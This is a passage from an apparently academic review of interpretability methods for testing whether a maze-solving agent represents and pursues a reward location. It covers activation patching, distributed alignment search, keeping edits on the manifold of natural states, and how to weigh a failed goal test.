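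Their broader argument is that later layers don't have to read all the variation that inputs cause in natural states, so a good representation can include a large unread part. They add that copying between real runs stays within the states that inputs can produce. That is true of whole-state patching but usually not of patching along a direction. In the table, only (5, 0, 5) is a state that some input produces. Even copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, although each of its values is ordinary by itself. The misleading copy, by contrast, gives the second unit a value it never has.

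They also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the layer of units changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, and they take this as a failure to find anything. They note that halving a preference in log-odds can mean moving a probability only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 started at odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and reducing the log-odds by 46.7 percent brings that to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because three components with the same effect would change the answer.

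Makelov and colleagues' objection to another experiment, on factual recall, seems stronger. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only reproduce the source input's answer. For the same reason, a direction for a goal test needs training on many mazes and testing on new ones.

Neither side would use the direction in the layer of units to explain how GPT-2 chooses a name, but they disagree about whether a clearer case would reveal hidden structure or mislead. Whichever side is right, an effect that depends on a unit that is always 0 in ordinary runs does not support a claim about how an agent normally pursues rewards.

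### When a part has more effect than the whole

The last copy in the three-unit table raises the output to 9.3, although copying the whole state raises it only to 5. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base vectors, and let w be the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each activation. To first order, patching along a unit direction d changes the output by

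(w·d)(d·Δ).

Adding this up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. Copying one part therefore has a larger effect than copying the whole exactly when the remaining parts together lower the output. The formula is exact for the three-unit network because that network is linear. Copying the whole state changes the output by 4, of which the halfway direction contributes 8.3 and the rest contributes −4.3. Moving from x = 1 to x = 5 never changes the second unit, but copying the halfway direction raises it to 2.5, and copying the rest returns it to 0.

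If θ is the angle between w and Δ, and is less than 90 degrees, the largest possible effect of one direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole. This is about 2.1 in the three-unit network. Across many of their language tasks, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives 3.3. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, so it favors directions near this maximum.

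They measured this in 14 language models on 90 tasks, first at the last vector before the output, where copying the whole state is the same as replacing the input. They found 1,124 cases where a single direction could have a larger effect than replacing the input, and DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect in 1,096 of them. The median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of replacing the input, depending on the model. When they trained from the same starting directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the result was typically within 3 percent of it, so the excess came mostly from the training objective.

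In six smaller models, they compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they also copied a second region. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4 percent of the effect of replacing the input.

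Much of the excess came from changes in attention. In one review, copying the whole vector at the verb produced 9 percent of the full effect on the answer, while patching along the DAS direction produced 86 percent. The DAS patch had made the last word attend more to the verb, and its effect fell to 9 percent when all later attention patterns were held at their original values. Checking the edit's size would not detect this, because a patch along one direction is never longer than Δ.

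Comparing a direction's effect with the effect of copying the whole state doesn't prove the direction right or wrong. The misleading copy in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state. In GPT-2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than whole-state patching, at 140.7 percent against 123.6 percent.

### Using whole-state patching as a reference in a goal test

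Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, either alone or as the extra effect it has when one other region of the same layer changes too, whichever is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference isn't clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

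They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. The maze agent has no attention, but limiting later units to their natural ranges, as Liu and Chen did, could serve a similar purpose.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent is at a junction where different steps lead to A and B. The log-odds of stepping toward B are −3 when the real reward is at A and 3 when it is at B. Starting from the maze with the reward at A, copying the whole record from a matched maze raises the log-odds by 2, to −1. Patching along a learned direction instead raises them by 5, to 2.

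The agent now steps toward B after the learned edit, so it seems to pass the test. But the edit's effect is 5, which is 2.5 times the effect of 2 that the record has as the agent normally uses it. The other 3 came from the choice of direction. If the whole record had no effect, the pass would be almost no evidence about how the agent normally chooses its route.

The failure of the whole-state patch isn't evidence against the goal either, since the agent may be acting on other copies of the location. The reference in step 1 adds only one other region, so it would miss a record that has an effect only when three or more copies change together. In an agent with many copies, the experimenter should treat all the known copies as a single site.

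Moving the real reward to B also gives a useful comparison. If the agent ignores a real reward at B but goes there after a learned edit, the edit has probably caused behavior that the agent's own record of the reward wouldn't cause.

An experimenter can avoid most of the excess by not training the direction to have a larger effect. In the language models, the plain difference between two groups' averages had close to the same effect as whole-state patching on most tasks, without any training. The experimenter can also train the direction to match the whole-state effect, or include a penalty for unnatural states, as in Grant and colleagues' counterfactual latent loss. But if the direction was trained to match the whole-state effect, the experimenter can't count that match as a finding. The test has to measure something the training didn't fix, such as whether the agent takes a detour to B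 when a new wall blocks the direct route.

Tanyel and Ayvaz took all their measurements on language models choosing a next word. An agent acts many times, and a small excess at each junction could accumulate and lead it to a different destination, so the experimenter should compare complete routes as well as single steps.

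## Constraining a constructed edit to natural states

Copying a state from a real run only works if some real input contains the world the experimenter wants. Otherwise the experimenter has to construct the state, and can keep it close to natural states by correcting a finished edit, training the editing method to produce more natural states, or moving the state along a curve fitted to natural ones. These methods all pull the edited state toward states the network already produces, so they can also weaken or remove the intended change.

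### Projecting an edit onto nearby natural states

*Projection* replaces an edited state h with the closest point on an approximation of the natural states. With a local PCA plane, where μ is the average of the natural states closest to h and the columns of Q are the plane's directions, the corrected state is

μ + QQᵀ(h − μ).

Projecting h onto the plane keeps the part of h − μ that lies in the plane and discards the rest. Projecting h onto a convex hull replaces it with the closest weighted average of natural states.

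Neither version needs training. Grant and colleagues suggest projection as a practical safeguard against hidden pathways, but in their ReLU network the projected state was a midpoint that the network misclassified. A small sample of natural states also limits how much detail projection can keep. Thirty neighbors span at most 29 dimensions, so in a layer with 32,768 activations, projection replaces most of the detail of a particular maze with the neighbors' average.

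The choice of natural states matters even more. In the layer that stores the reward's position in two copies, both copies are near −1.5 when the reward is at A and near 1.5 when it is at B. An edit that changes only the first copy from its A value to its B value gives (1.5, −1.5). If the sample includes rewards at every position, the plane is the line where the two copies are equal. The nearest point on that line is (0, 0), so projection puts the reward halfway between A and B. With n equally strong copies, changing one and then projecting moves the reward only 1/n of the way from A to B, or 9 percent with eleven copies.

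Using only natural states with the reward at B avoids this, because an average of states that a linear probe classifies as B is also classified as B. But the projection would then turn even an unedited A state into a B state, so the projection itself makes the edit. The result may also average states from mazes with different walls. To prevent that, the experimenter needs B states that match the original maze in everything except the reward's location, and could then copy one of those states instead of constructing an edit.

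### Training an edit to match natural states

Grant and colleagues build the constraint into the edit's training. They start from the learned coordinates of distributed alignment search (DAS). For each training edit, they find natural states that have all the values the edited state should have, such as a reward at B and an open corridor, and average them. They call this average a *counterfactual latent vector*, c. If ĥ is the edited state, the *counterfactual latent loss* is

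½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c),

where cos is the cosine similarity. In the example with two copies, let c be (1.5, 1.5). An edit that produces exactly this state has a loss of −0.5. The conflicting pair (1.5, −1.5) has a loss of 4.5, and (6, 6), which is four times too strong, has a loss of 19.75. Unlike projection onto a plane, this loss therefore penalizes an edit that overshoots in a natural direction. The cosine term only ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so the distance term dominates when activations are large.

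They first added this loss, with a small weight, to the usual DAS loss for a 7-billion-parameter language model. The task involved continuous quantities, so the dataset rarely contained an input with exactly the right values, and they had to generate one for each edit. Small weights reduced the earth mover's distance between edited and natural states without reducing accuracy.

They also tried applying the loss only to the coordinates under study, without the behavioral loss. The test used artificial vectors with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise, which a small classifier sorted into ten classes. They learned the coordinates on eight classes and tested them on a group that included the other two. With the behavioral loss, the earth mover's distance along the two features was 0.032, and the edits produced the intended class 99.7 percent of the time. With the new loss, the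 distance fell to 0.007 and accuracy was 99.9 percent. The fall may be somewhat exaggerated, because they kept the coordinates with the highest accuracy for the behavioral loss and those with the smallest distance for the new loss. The new loss also did better in a harder test, in which they learned the coordinates on four closely spaced classes and applied them to four widely spaced ones, or the reverse.

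The main advantage of this version for a goal test is that its training never uses the agent's behavior, so the agent's arrival at B can still count as evidence, unlike with ordinary DAS. The coordinates may also work for worlds that no input shows. After learning them on ordinary mazes, the experimenter could combine the reward's location from one maze with the walls from another, even if no available maze has both.

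The loss needs natural states for every combination of values used in training, so the experimenter can't train with it on impossible worlds. The average of those states may be unnatural if they differ in a fact that nobody labeled, and training toward averages could make edited states too similar to one another. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller departure from natural states makes activating a hidden pathway less likely but doesn't rule it out.

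### Following a curve through natural states

Suppose a corridor forms a ring, and a layer records the reward's angle θ around it as (cos θ, sin θ). The natural states then form a circle with radius 1. If A and B are at opposite points, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the straight line between them passes through (0, 0). No position of the reward produces that state, and it is equally far from every natural state. One halfway point along the circle is (0, 1), which puts the reward a quarter of the way around the ring.

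Shorter moves do less damage. The midpoint of a straight line between the states for two places is 0.71 from the center if the places are a quarter turn apart, and 0.92 if they are an eighth of a turn apart. But even a short steering vector works only at the state it was calculated for. The vector that moves the reward from 0 to 90 degrees is (−1, 1). Adding it to the state at 90 degrees should move the reward to 180 degrees, but it gives (−1, 2), which points to about 117 degrees and is more than twice the natural length. This could be one reason the maze agent's cheese vector worked only near the cheese's original position.

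*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* describes a way to follow such a curve in a real network. The main experiments used the language model Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. The method has four steps:

1. Use PCA to reduce the state at the last token to 64 components.
2. Average these components over all prompts with the same answer, which gives one point for each day.
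3. Fit a *cubic spline*, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the points. This gives a function s(u) with a state for every position u along the curve.
4. Choose a position, replace the 64 components with s(u), and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

The method doesn't need much data. The weekday task used 49 prompts, the month task 84, the letter task 48 and the age task 909. But the experimenter needs labels and has to know how the values are arranged, for example that the days form a cycle.

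The researchers moved from one answer to another through 50 points, along either the curve or a straight line. On the curve, the model's answers changed in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line, probability jumped between answers that aren't neighbors. Near the middle, unrelated words together sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

They measured this difference with a *naturalness energy*. They fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output distributions, then measured how far each output on the steering path was from that curve. The distance between an output distribution p and a distribution q on the curve is

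d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero when the two are identical. The energy adds up the distances to the nearest q along the whole path.

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The energy was about 2.8 times lower on the curve. Since each energy is a sum over 50 points, the average distance in the age task was 0.27 on the straight line and 0.10 on the curve. These correspond to typical overlaps, Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), of 0.76 and 0.90. For weekdays, the overlaps were 0.98 and 0.99, so even the straight line was only slightly unnatural on average. The comparison also slightly favors the curve, because edits along the straight line replaced the entire state, while edits along the curve replaced only 64 components and kept the rest from the prompt.

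Low energy isn't enough for a goal test. An edit that does nothing has almost no energy, because the agent's original behavior is natural. An agent with five actions may also produce nearly every mixture of them in some maze, so few outputs would look unnatural. Low energy also doesn't rule out an unnatural state that produces a natural output. Such states seem to exist, because the researchers had to guard against them when they searched for activations that would reproduce a path of natural outputs. In three of the four tasks, they penalized unusual vector lengths to keep the search out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". The paths they found were then closer to the fitted curve than straight lines were.

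If the experimenter has natural states with the reward at B, they don't need a curve to reach B, because the edit ends at the average of those states with or without one. The curve is more useful when B lies between recorded places. The state the spline predicts there is only a guess, but the experimenter can check the method by leaving out a recorded place, fitting the spline to the others, and comparing the predicted state with the real one.

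A location in a maze has two coordinates, so a closer parallel is an experiment in which researchers gave Llama long random walks on a 5×5 grid of words. Llama's activations formed a curved sheet, and the researchers fitted a two-dimensional spline to it. Moving the activations along one of the spline's coordinates changed the predicted vertical position with little effect on the horizontal one, and moving them along the other did the reverse.

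### The curve in a video world model

*Manifold Steering* also studies a small video model of Mountain Car, a task where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. The model predicts the next frame from the current frame and the driver's action. The researchers recorded 100 runs, labeled the encoder's 64-number states with the car's true position, and fitted a curve to those states. They then changed the car's encoded position from near the bottom of the valley to near the goal.

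Along the curve, the predicted frames showed the car driving smoothly uphill. Along the straight line, the car became blurred or had no clear position, then jumped to the end. Across 30 pairs of positions, edits along the straight line had an average distance of 2.22 from the natural curve, compared with 0.20 for edits that followed the curve.

The frames are the best evidence here. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along a curve of "behavior", but this is much weaker evidence because they calculated the behavior from how close the same activations were to the average state for each position.

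This curve also shows a danger of projection. The states for the car at the far wall and at the goal are close together, although the two places are at opposite ends of the track. Projecting a slightly wrong state onto the nearest natural one could therefore switch the car's represented position from one end to the other.

The researchers acknowledge that all their experiments changed the model's output directly. In a goal test, the edited location is an intermediate fact that the agent uses to choose an action, so it is unclear how much following the curve would help.

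### Changing a second fact by accident

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a case where a straight-line edit changes a fact it should leave alone. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution's mean and standard deviation. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the model's states for means between 300 and 700 lay along a curve.

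To move the mean from 300 to 500, they subtracted the average state for a mean of 300 from the average state for 700, then added half the difference to the model's state. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions were spread far too widely. An edit along a fitted spline kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. As a rough explanation, suppose the halfway state makes the model mix its predictions for 300 and 700 equally. The mixture would have a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. They made these edits at the last layer, so there was almost no later computation that could correct or amplify the error.

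However, the widely spread prediction may not come from an off-manifold state. When a real list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions also became widely spread and took about 300 tokens to settle. The straight-line edit may therefore have produced a state close to a natural one, but for the wrong situation, in which the mean is uncertain. A similar edit to a maze agent might make its record of the reward's location vague. If the agent then wandered, its behavior would be poor evidence about its goal.

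Sarfati and colleagues also built a path from probes instead of average states. They trained a classifier to distinguish nine means and interpolated between its weight vectors, so the steering direction changed along the path. Even with a changing direction, accurate probes didn't guarantee good edits. The classifier was 87 to 99 percent accurate, depending on the layer, but the edits preserved the spread only for means between 300 and 500.

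Editing two facts at once takes more data than editing one. In one study, adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation didn't reproduce the states for every combination of the two. With ten values for each fact, an experimenter might need data on many of the 100 combinations.

### Paths without labels

*Manifold Steering* also defines a path that needs no labeled positions. It uses a *Riemannian metric*, a rule that makes distances depend on where they are measured, so that moving through rare states costs more than moving through common ones. If e^(−E(h)) is proportional to the density of natural states at h, a short step there costs its length multiplied by

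1 / √(αe^(−E(h)) + β),

where α and β are positive constants. The edit then follows the cheapest path.

In the ring example, let e^(−E(h)) be 1 on the circle and 0 elsewhere, with α = 1. If β is 0.01, the path halfway around the circle has a length of about 3.1 under the metric, and the path straight across has a length of about 20. If β is 1, the lengths are 2.2 and 2, so the shortest path goes through the empty center. The result therefore depends on well-chosen constants and an accurate density, which is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions. The researchers used this metric to explain their method but used splines in their experiments.

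Flow-based steering also changes direction along the way. Sarfati and colleagues mention a 2026 method called ODESteer, which follows gradients between two clusters of states. Such a method needs small steps. On the ring, going halfway around in 4 steps, each in the direction of the circle at that point, leaves the state at 2.6 times its natural length, while taking 100 steps leaves it only 5 percent too long.

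### Correcting edits with a generative model

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to model natural states without labels or assumptions about their shape. The network is a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators. During training, it receives a natural state mixed with random noise and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the state. They trained such models on one billion states from the middle layer of each of two Llama models.

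To correct an edit, they follow four steps:

1. Make the edit, then rescale each activation using its natural mean and standard deviation. Call the result z.
2. Mix z with random noise ε to get (1 − t)z + tε. They used t = 0.5.
3. Remove the noise in about 20 small steps, using the diffusion model's predictions.
4. Undo the rescaling and run the rest of the language model.

The noise hides the finer details of the edited state, and the diffusion model fills in details that natural states usually have.

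They steered language models toward positive sentiment, toward 500 features from a sparse autoencoder, and toward three personas such as "evil". In each case, the correction made the text more fluent for the same strength of the intended concept. It also allowed stronger edits at the same fluency. For positive sentiment, a corrected edit 1.6 times as long as the average activation vector produced text as fluent as an uncorrected edit 1.2 times as long. For the evil persona, a corrected edit at strength 3 matched an uncorrected one at strength 2, though both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency.

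The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation vector. A goal test should use a steering vector of natural strength, which is usually much shorter, so the correction would probably help less.

The correction also changes unedited states. In the larger language model, it increased next-word prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder. Luo and colleagues note that their model treats each token separately, so it can't resolve a conflict between records at different positions in a text. Its only information about the current input is what remains in the noisy state.

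A similar model for the maze agent would have to cover a layer eight times as large as the one in the larger Llama model. The agent's 200 million training steps could supply only a fifth of the one billion states, but an experimenter can generate as many new mazes as they need.

### Realism against keeping the edit

The noise level t controls how much of the edit survives. We can calculate this for the example with two copies if the natural states follow a normal distribution and the diffusion model is perfect. In a direction where natural states have a standard deviation of s, the correction keeps on average a fraction

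s(1 − t) / √(s²(1 − t)² + t²)

of the edited value. The variance s² is 1.9 in the direction where the copies agree and 0.1 in the direction where they differ. The last column of the table is for an edit that correctly changed both copies to 1.5.

| Noise level t | Agreeing part kept (%) | Conflicting part kept (%) | Correct B edits that end up nearer A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98 | 78 | 0 |
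| 0.5 | 81 | 30 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 8 | 30 |

Low noise leaves most of a conflict in place, and the high noise needed to remove it also removes much of the intended change. Even at t = 0.5, an edit that changed only one copy ends up at (0.45, −0.45) on average, so the copies still conflict and neither is near A or B.

A correction can also replace a rare world with a common one. Suppose the rescaled records for A and B are 3 units apart in some direction, with natural states packed tightly around each. At t = 0.5, a perfect diffusion model turns about 7 percent of correct B edits back into A if the two places are equally common. If only one natural state in a hundred has the reward at B, the share rises to about 37 percent, because a noisy state between the two is then much more likely to have come from A.

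This could mislead a test of the maze agent. The cheese was always in the top-right region during training, so a diffusion model trained on states from those mazes might move a record of cheese at the bottom left back toward the top right. The agent would then go to the top right whether it was seeking the cheese or the corner, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that it ignores cheese. Training the diffusion model on states from mazes with cheese in many places would reduce this risk, although some of those mazes would be unlike the ones the agent was trained on.

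No natural state represents an impossible world, so a complete correction has to remove an edit that describes one. In the toy maze, the record (1, 1, 1) has rewards at both A and B. The nearest natural records, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), have only one reward each, and the nearest point in the convex hull is (0.5, 0.5, 1), with half a reward in each place.

| Method | Data it needs | Where it is most useful | Main danger to the edit |
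|---|---|---|---|
| Local plane or convex hull | A sample of natural states from the intended world | Removing small errors where there are many natural states | Averages the target fact or the walls |
| Counterfactual latent loss | Natural states for each combination of labeled values | Learning an edit without using the agent's behavior | Pulls edited states toward an average |
| Fitted curve | Labeled states at several known positions | Reaching a target between recorded positions | Changes a second fact that the curve doesn't cover |
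| Density-based path | A reliable estimate of how common each state is | Moving between states when positions have no labels | Cuts through a gap if the constants are wrong |
| Diffusion model | Very many unlabeled states | Repairing very strong edits | Replaces a rare world with a common one |

### Reading the target fact again

After any correction, the experimenter has to check that the state still encodes the reward at B. They should use a probe that played no part in designing the edit, and the probe's reading should fall within the range for real B states. The experimenter can exclude trials in which the correction removed this encoding, as long as they select those trials by the probe's reading, not by where the agent went, and report how many they excluded.

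If the corrections keep removing the edit, the experimenter can alternate between correcting and editing again. In the example with two copies, projecting (1.5, −1.5) gives (0, 0). Setting the first copy back to 1.5 and projecting again gives (0.75, 0.75), the next round gives (1.125, 1.125), and the remaining distance to (1.5, 1.5) halves each time. The second copy follows the first, although the experimenter never edited it directly. If the method instead ends up switching between two states, no state in the approximation has the value the experimenter is trying to write.

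The experimenter can test the correction by itself in two control runs, applying it to an unedited state with the reward at A in the first and to a natural state with the reward at B in the second. The agent should still go to A in the first run and to B in the second. If it fails in either, the correction may have damaged something the agent needs, and the same damage could explain a failure after the edit.

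## Interpreting a failed goal test

The hypothesis under test is that the agent heads for wherever it represents the reward. If it doesn't go to B after an edit, it may lack the goal, but there are other explanations to rule out first. The most useful first step is to check whether the unedited agent goes to B when a real reward is there, because that separates problems with the goal from problems with the edit.

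### Rival explanations for a failure

If the agent lacks the goal, it should also ignore a real reward at B, in every kind of maze. It should still travel competently to a place that a rival hypothesis predicts, such as the top-right corner.

The goal may instead apply only in some contexts, so that the agent goes to a real reward at B in some kinds of maze and ignores it in others. Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether the maze agent would go to the cheese from three distances: from the cheese to the top-right corner in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese both in a straight line and in steps. A simple statistical model was right in 82.4 percent of new mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting the cheese. An experimenter can fit such a model to unedited runs and use it to predict in which mazes the edit should fail. If the edit fails mostly in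 those mazes, the failures are not evidence against a goal that applies only in the others.

Another object can also draw the agent away from its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The agent received a map of a grid as text and moved one square at a time toward a goal square. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. An agent like this could have the goal and still fail a test because of an object the experimenter considered irrelevant.

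If the agent goes to a real reward at B but not to an edited one, the edit may not have taken hold. In that case, probes at later layers should still place the reward at A, and the agent should go competently to A. Arghal and colleagues had a similar problem when they patched in activations from grids with the agent or the goal square in a different place. Probes could read both locations approximately from a single layer, but patching one layer at the probed positions didn't change the agent's moves. Patching worked only when it covered every layer, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the last token before the move. An experimenter who tried only the single-layer patch might have concluded that the agent ignored the goal square, even though about 87 percent of its ordinary moves were optimal.

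The edit may also have damaged other facts in the agent's internal map, so that the agent acts sensibly on a wrong map, for example by walking toward a corridor that the map now shows as open. To check for this, the experimenter can decode the whole map from the edited run and work out the best move on it. Arghal and colleagues did this for unedited runs. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map (37.4 to 88.4 percent across conditions). Some of these matches must be luck, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. Overall, the decoded map predicted the agent's moves slightly less well than the real grid did (82.5 percent versus 87 percent). Still, many of the agent's errors may have come from a poor map rather than a missing goal.

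Finally, the network may be unable to act well in the edited state. It then fails the corridor test, which doesn't depend on the reward's location, and no target explains its moves. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, provide a way to quantify this. Their measure is the average of

log π(move) − log(1/n),

where n is the number of available moves and π is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker gives to the agent's actual move. The model can have any level of competence, and they use the level that fits best. A mouse that chooses between two directions and goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19. Always going toward it scores 0.69, and moving at random scores 0.

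After a failed edit, the experimenter could calculate this score for A, B and the corner. A high score for A alone would suggest that the agent is acting on the old record, while scores near zero for all three would suggest that it can't act or is pursuing something else. An agent that always avoids a target gets the same score as one that always approaches it, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

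Interpreting a partial failure requires an estimate of how often the agent could have succeeded. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its capabilities toward a given goal, and estimates those capabilities from subtasks. The same method can be applied to an edited agent. If the agent completes only 60 percent of corridors as long as the route to B, we shouldn't expect it to reach B much more often than that. Reaching B in 54 percent of runs would then be 90 percent of what it could do, and reaching B in 15 percent of runs would be 25 percent.

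### How much one failure should count

How strongly a failed test counts against the goal depends on how likely the edit was to break the agent's internal state. In an example with invented numbers, the experimenter starts with a 50 percent credence that the agent has the goal. If the agent has the goal and its state is intact, it goes to B 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it goes to B 20 percent of the time. Let b be the chance that the edit breaks the state, assumed to be the same with or without the goal.

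An agent with the goal then fails with probability

0.1(1 − b) + 0.8b,

and an agent without it fails with probability 0.8. Because the goal started at 50 percent, its probability after a failure is the first number divided by the sum of the two. If b is 60 percent, this is 0.52/1.32, or about 39 percent. If b is 5 percent, it is 0.135/0.935, or about 14 percent.

For a success, the experimenter also has to allow for a hidden pathway. Let q be the chance that the edit activates one that sends the agent to B whatever its goal. An agent with the goal succeeds with probability

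q + (1 − q)(0.9(1 − b) + 0.2b),

and an agent without it succeeds with probability q + 0.2(1 − q). The table shows the resulting probability of the goal, in percent.

| Chance of a broken state | After a failure | After a success, q = 0 | After a success, q = 20% | After a success, q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 81 | 71 | 61 |
| 60% | 39 | 71 | 62 | 55 |

The value of q doesn't change how strongly a failure counts against the goal, because a hidden pathway of this kind makes failures rarer by the same factor whether or not the network has the goal. But a high q can make a success much weaker evidence for the goal. With a 5 percent chance of a broken state and a 50 percent chance of a hidden pathway, a success raises the probability of the goal only from 50 to 61 percent, while a failure lowers it from 50 to 14 percent.

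Repeating the test helps only if the faults are independent. Suppose b is 60 percent and the agent fails in ten mazes. If each maze has its own separate chance of a broken state, the probability that the agent has the goal falls to about 1 percent. But if the same flawed vector breaks the state in either all ten mazes or none, the probability falls only to 37.5 percent, and further failures with that vector won't lower it. The experimenter would then learn more from one failure with a differently designed edit than from many more with the same one.

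### Three positive controls

A positive control is a test that should succeed if the method works. One option is to make the same kind of edit to a network known to have the goal, such as an agent that trained with rewards all over the maze and reliably goes to them. Its activations will store the reward's location differently, so the experimenter has to repeat the whole procedure, from finding where the location is stored to setting the strength of the edit. If this agent also fails the test, the procedure is probably at fault.

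If the procedure succeeds in another network, it can work, but it may still have failed in the network under test. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, stress that different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Activations may be easier to read than raw weights, but the result is a reason not to assume that two networks with the same goal look alike inside. The experimenter could get a closer match by further training a copy of the network under test with rewards in more places, although that training might also change the record.

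Testing a network known to lack the goal is also useful. If the network known to have the goal passes 80 percent of tests and the one known to lack it passes 15 percent, these rates can replace the invented ones. A failure then lowers the probability that the network under test has the goal from 50 percent to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.85), or about 19 percent. This assumes that the edit breaks the network under test about as often as it breaks the other two.

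A second control supplies the same world state through the input, by putting a real reward at B. If the agent goes there, it can reach B and has some reason to. If it also goes to a real reward at A, and the routes to A and B differ from the first step, something in its activations must distinguish the two places and affect its moves. If the agent still fails after the edit, the failure can't mean that it ignores where the reward is. Either the edit went wrong, or the agent relies on something other than the edited record.

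That other thing might be an undiscovered copy of the reward's location or a different target that always accompanies the reward. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Putting real cheese at B can't separate these two targets, because the yellow moves with the cheese. An edit might separate them if the network keeps a separate record of each. If moving the recorded cheese has no effect but moving the recorded yellow object redirects the agent, the yellow object is the better candidate for its target. The input control also can't help with impossible worlds, since no real input shows them.

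The third control is an equally unnatural edit to a fact that is irrelevant to the goal. With the real reward at A, the experimenter could change the record of a side corridor that is behind the agent and not on any route to A. The edited state should be as far from natural states as in the main test, by the same measures. If the agent gets lost, departures of that size are enough to disrupt it, and the failure in the main test is weak evidence about its goal. If it still goes to A, unnaturalness alone probably didn't cause the failure. But networks are much more sensitive in some directions than in others, so two edits that are equally far from natural states can do different amounts of damage. The edit to the side corridor may also miss the part of the network that reads the reward's location, which could be the part that broke in the main test.

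Passing a check is stronger evidence that a state is intact if broken states rarely pass. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that intact states pass 95 percent of the time and broken ones 20 percent. Passing then lowers the chance that the state is broken from 60 to 24 percent, and a failed goal test leaves a 25 percent chance that the network has the goal, instead of 39 percent. Passing a second, independent check that is equally accurate would lower the chance that it has the goal to 15 percent. A second probe that misses the same broken states as the first would lower it much less.

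### Should a real goal survive an odd internal state?

Some researchers would treat a failure in an unusual state as informative in itself. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's "true" goals may be those that predict its behavior well when conditions change, whereas spurious goals fit only one set of conditions. On this view, a goal that disappears after a modest edit was never a good description of the agent. Goals that survive such edits are also desirable in practice, because people will use trained systems in situations unlike their training, where the internal states may be unusual too. And since Othello networks can predict legal moves on unreachable boards, it seems reasonable to expect an agent to cope with some unusual states.

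But MacDermott and colleagues offer this as an idea for future work. Their measure covers only the conditions in which the experimenter observed the agent, and they warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean it is absent.

The opposing view is that nobody can judge an agent by what it does after an edit has destroyed its picture of the world. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give this view some formal support in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They ask whether an observer who already knows an agent's goal can predict its choices after someone sets part of the world to a fixed value.

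In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments work in its training population, where 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure. Another drug then gives every patient good blood pressure. At least two models of the world fit everything the AI could have observed in training. In one, the first treatment works for 20 percent of the new patients and the second treatment for 80 percent. In the other, the first works for 80 percent and the second for 40 percent. Even an observer who knows that the AI's goal is the best average outcome can't tell which treatment it will choose.

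In this simple case, the observer can rule out the first treatment only if

P₂(z, works) + P₁(z, doesn't work) > 1,

where z is the forced value. P₂(z, works) is the probability that a patient on the second treatment naturally had that value and the treatment worked, and P₁ is defined in the same way for the first. Neither term can be larger than the share of patients who naturally had z, so that share must be more than half. In the example, the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2. If z is a state that never occurred in training, both terms are zero and the observer can't rule out anything.

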